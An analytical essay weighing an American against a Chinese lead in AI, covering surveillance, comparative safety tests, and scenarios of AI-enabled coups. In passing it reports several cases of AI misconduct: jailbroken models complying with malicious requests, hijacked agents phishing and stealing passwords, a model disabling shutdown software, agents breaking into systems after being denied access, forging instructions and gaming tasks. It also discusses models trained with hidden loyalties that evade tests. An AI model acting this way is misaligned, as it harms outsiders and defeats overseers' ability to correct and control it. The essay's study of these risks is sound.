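In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Anthropic says this allowed repression on a scale that people alone could not have achieved. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from the region and found that the system behind it flagged people for officers to investigate, for reasons such as using too much electricity. Officers still had to question and detain the suspects. A government with AI that could weigh all the records on a suspect would need fewer officers for this work, though it would need some until robots could make arrests.

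Anthropic adds that China has exported these tools and that they have helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. Cheap surveillance probably helps a government that already wants to watch its opponents, but it is less clear that it turns other governments into autocracies. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear with the old American hope that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and they see no better reason to expect Chinese networks to make other governments more repressive.

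Chinese models may also be an unreliable way to spread official opinion. DeepSeek's models did repeat four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models in a September 2025 test, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes how CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on a DeepSeek model's answers. The DeepSeek model had answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that evidence showed the state had held them in "internment-type facilities".

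### Are Chinese models less safe?

The September 2025 test also produced the best-known comparison of model safety. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests and the American models with 8%. The testers also planted instructions meant to divert AI agents from their users' tasks. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the best American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation.

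The test was part of Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article about a later test, suggests that the centre probably has a political agenda. That is a good reason to look for other tests, though political motives can't easily explain the gap between 8% and 94%. A better reason for caution is that the Chinese models tested all came from one company and are now old.

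The newer results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) are less one-sided. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released the model in June.

| What CAISI tried | How GLM-5.2 responded |
|---|---|
| 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, plain and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak |
| 10 tasks of building attacks on software, with no malicious purpose stated | Never refused |
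| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| 31 public methods of hijacking an agent | None succeeded |
| Hijacking methods that an automated system kept refining | Held out longer than other open models, but not as long as closed American ones |

CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, because people who download the model can run it without any. The test is therefore a fair guide to what a criminal could get from each model, but a weaker guide to how carefully each company trained its model. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests, so much of the difference in safety comes from the decision to publish weights. Some American companies also publish theirs, and the leading Chinese companies are starting to withhold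 them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3, like those on GLM-5.2, did not stop it from trying to build attacks on software. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no defenders, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so the results don't show whose safeguards are better. But a model that is mediocre at hacking and that anyone can download may do more harm than a better one behind filters.

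Chinese companies also publish little about safety. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. The firm found published safety results for only 31 of the models (3.6%), and only nine of those had results by the day of release. The companies may have tested other models privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies.

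These tests are mostly about misuse, and there is less evidence on which country's AI is more likely to escape control. Fangcun, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October. When the test revealed that a shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time, but 2% of the time when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 models in several respects, but warned that it often seemed to detect that it was being tested. We don't have the same tests on American models, so we can't say which country's models are worse.

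Judging by known accidents, American companies look more dangerous, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare. But Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, explains why we might not hear about a Chinese equivalent. He reviewed the technical papers that Chinese companies published in 2026 and found their agents gaming tasks in much the same way as American ones. DeepSeek admitted that its model had reached the website GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official instructions and brought down internal systems. No company admitted that an agent had broken out of a properly secured test or harmed an outsider.

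Neither country requires companies to tell the public about such incidents, though Chinese law requires them to report serious ones to the authorities. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did, and Colville thinks a Chinese victim would be less likely to speak out. The short list of known Chinese accidents could mean that Chinese agents are weaker, or that other accidents there have not been made public.

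### How a leader or company could seize power

The preference for an American win depends heavily on the assumption that American institutions would restrain whoever controlled the AI. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how that restraint could fail. Anyone who seizes power today needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the state running, and coups often fail because too few of them cooperate. AI could remove this obstacle in several ways.

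A head of state could use AI to seize power openly. As an army replaces soldiers with AI systems, someone must decide whose orders those systems follow. If they obey the president even when an order is illegal, the president no longer needs officers to cooperate. The same applies to tax offices, police forces and intelligence agencies. Each step might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, and the danger would become obvious only when the president gave an illegal order and the systems carried it out.

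A company executive or a few engineers could secretly prepare to seize power by training a model to behave normally while remaining loyal to them. Companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and end up in models that armed forces buy. Ordinary tests might miss the loyalty, especially if the model can detect when it is being tested. The plotters might not need most of the army, because small forces have carried out coups while everyone else waited to see who would win.

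Exclusive access is another route. If progress is very fast, a company's best internal model may be far better than anything available to Congress, the courts or other companies. The few people who can use it could have it plan a takeover, find flaws in military networks or design new weapons before outsiders know the model exists. An American company that kept its best models private would therefore make them harder for China to copy but easier for the company's own leaders to misuse.

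Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that developers and governments require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful models.

These scenarios give little basis for saying how likely a coup is. The open route requires an army that depends on AI far more than any does now, and the others require a large technical advantage or a loyalty that no inspection detects. Rival companies, state governments and human soldiers would also be obstacles. However, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper adds that a human coup could make it easier for AI to take over by itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry it out and couldn't easily get other people to supervise those systems.

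The risk of a coup narrows the difference between an American and a Chinese win but doesn't reverse it, at least if an unchecked American leader would be no worse than an unchecked Chinese one. In the opening table, an 80% chance that American checks fail still leaves a difference of 11. Amodei takes the danger seriously. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he worries that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button".

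### Rules in the two countries

American oversight of frontier AI depends largely on companies' own promises, which are a weak check on a company that expects to become more powerful than the people it made them to. The White House accord is voluntary, and Colville notes that no comprehensive federal rule requires companies to disclose incidents.

China has more binding rules than the United States, but according to SemiAnalysis they mostly cover particular applications and their effects on users. The Chinese government's AI safety framework recognises that a model might deceive its testers or evade its controls, but it places no compulsory duties on developers as their models become more capable. China can therefore be stricter than the United States about what a chatbot says to a customer without requiring more of a company that is training a dangerous model.

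The LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* raises the possibility that the Communist Party's determination to keep power might make a Chinese lead safer. A party that tolerates no rivals should be quick to see an uncontrolled AI as one. The post also mentions Chinese court rulings that protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, which the government has publicised even though they could reduce AI companies' sales. Chinese officials do talk about the danger. *China Closes the Technology Gap With the US* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, the minister for state security, warned that AI could threaten political and ideological security. Later that month Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing safety institute, wrote in a newspaper for Party officials that nobody should develop superintelligence until they can guarantee control over it.

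Chen was mainly worried about enemies using AI against the Party, which is a different problem from AI that nobody controls. The post also raises a practical difficulty, which is that an official who reports a fault may get into trouble for it. Even if the Party were very willing to stop a dangerous project, it might hear about it only after others had.

Even if the Party were better at keeping control, a Chinese win might not be better for the world. Suppose China had a 10% chance of losing control, and American checks had a 20% chance of failing. With the values in the opening example, a Chinese win would be better for the world only if America's chance of losing control were above 59%. If an unchecked leader were worth 80 to the world instead of 40, that threshold would fall to 25%. A few of the researchers in Amadori and colleagues' collection put the chance of catastrophe above 25%,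 though they would probably also put China's chance above 10%.

### Whether the danger is only asserted

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

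The next day, *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) called this "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He objects that the argument skips the steps between a better model and military domination. A country could lead in benchmark scores, hacking, robotics or the use of AI in factories, and different countries could lead in each. A lead matters only if it lets one side reliably do something on a large scale that the other can't counter. Drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, and a better model doesn't immediately provide any of these.

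He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese state.

This last objection is the weakest, because Amodei's two reasons cover both possibilities. If Chinese developers lose control of their AI, everyone is in danger, and if they don't, the Party has a powerful weapon. A fairer objection would be that he is too confident about the American side, since a lead is worth having only if American companies also keep control of their AI.

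The point about factories may favour Amodei. Bauschard says advocates of winning neglect manufacturing, energy and engineering talent, but China is strong in all three. If turning models into drones depends on factories, a lead in models would probably help China's army more than a lead of the same length would help the Pentagon.

Defenders of Amodei could also say that nobody can demonstrate a danger from AI systems that don't exist yet. One reader similarly complained that Ding's essay barely considers that AI might improve massively within a few years. These are reasons to prepare for a Chinese lead without waiting for proof. But Amodei still needs to explain how that lead would create the danger, because otherwise a government can't tell whether chip controls, more missiles or better network security would help most.

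Bauschard is right about domination, because China would have great trouble dictating terms to a nuclear-armed United States. The word "democracies" also covers countries in very different positions. Taiwan, which Beijing claims and which has no nuclear weapons, has much more to fear from AI-driven drones than France does.

### Who is first, by how much, and under what checks

The usual argument for preferring an American lead is that elections, courts and a free press check American leaders. This argument supports an American lead only as long as those checks work, and it would support a Canadian or Japanese lead equally well.

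The size of the lead needs its own justification. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead over China how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. If the main goal is for elected governments to set the rules, it isn't obvious that a sixteen-month lead would achieve much more than an eight-month one.

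A longer lead can also weaken the checks on whoever holds it. If several American companies have similar models and China is close behind, no executive or president can do much with AI that others can't resist. If one company is two years ahead of everyone, perhaps only its own staff and the government could stop its leaders from misusing the technology, and the government may want to misuse it too. Most people could be worse off under a two-year American lead that one person controls than under a six-month lead that several companies share and the courts can supervise.

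Chip controls and measures against distillation affect who leads and by how much, but they do not stop an American leader from ordering AI systems to break the law. Preventing this requires audits for hidden loyalties, shared access to the best models, and rules about whose orders military AI follows. Congress would have to pass such rules before the lead became large, because a leader who controlled the decisive system would have little reason to accept them.
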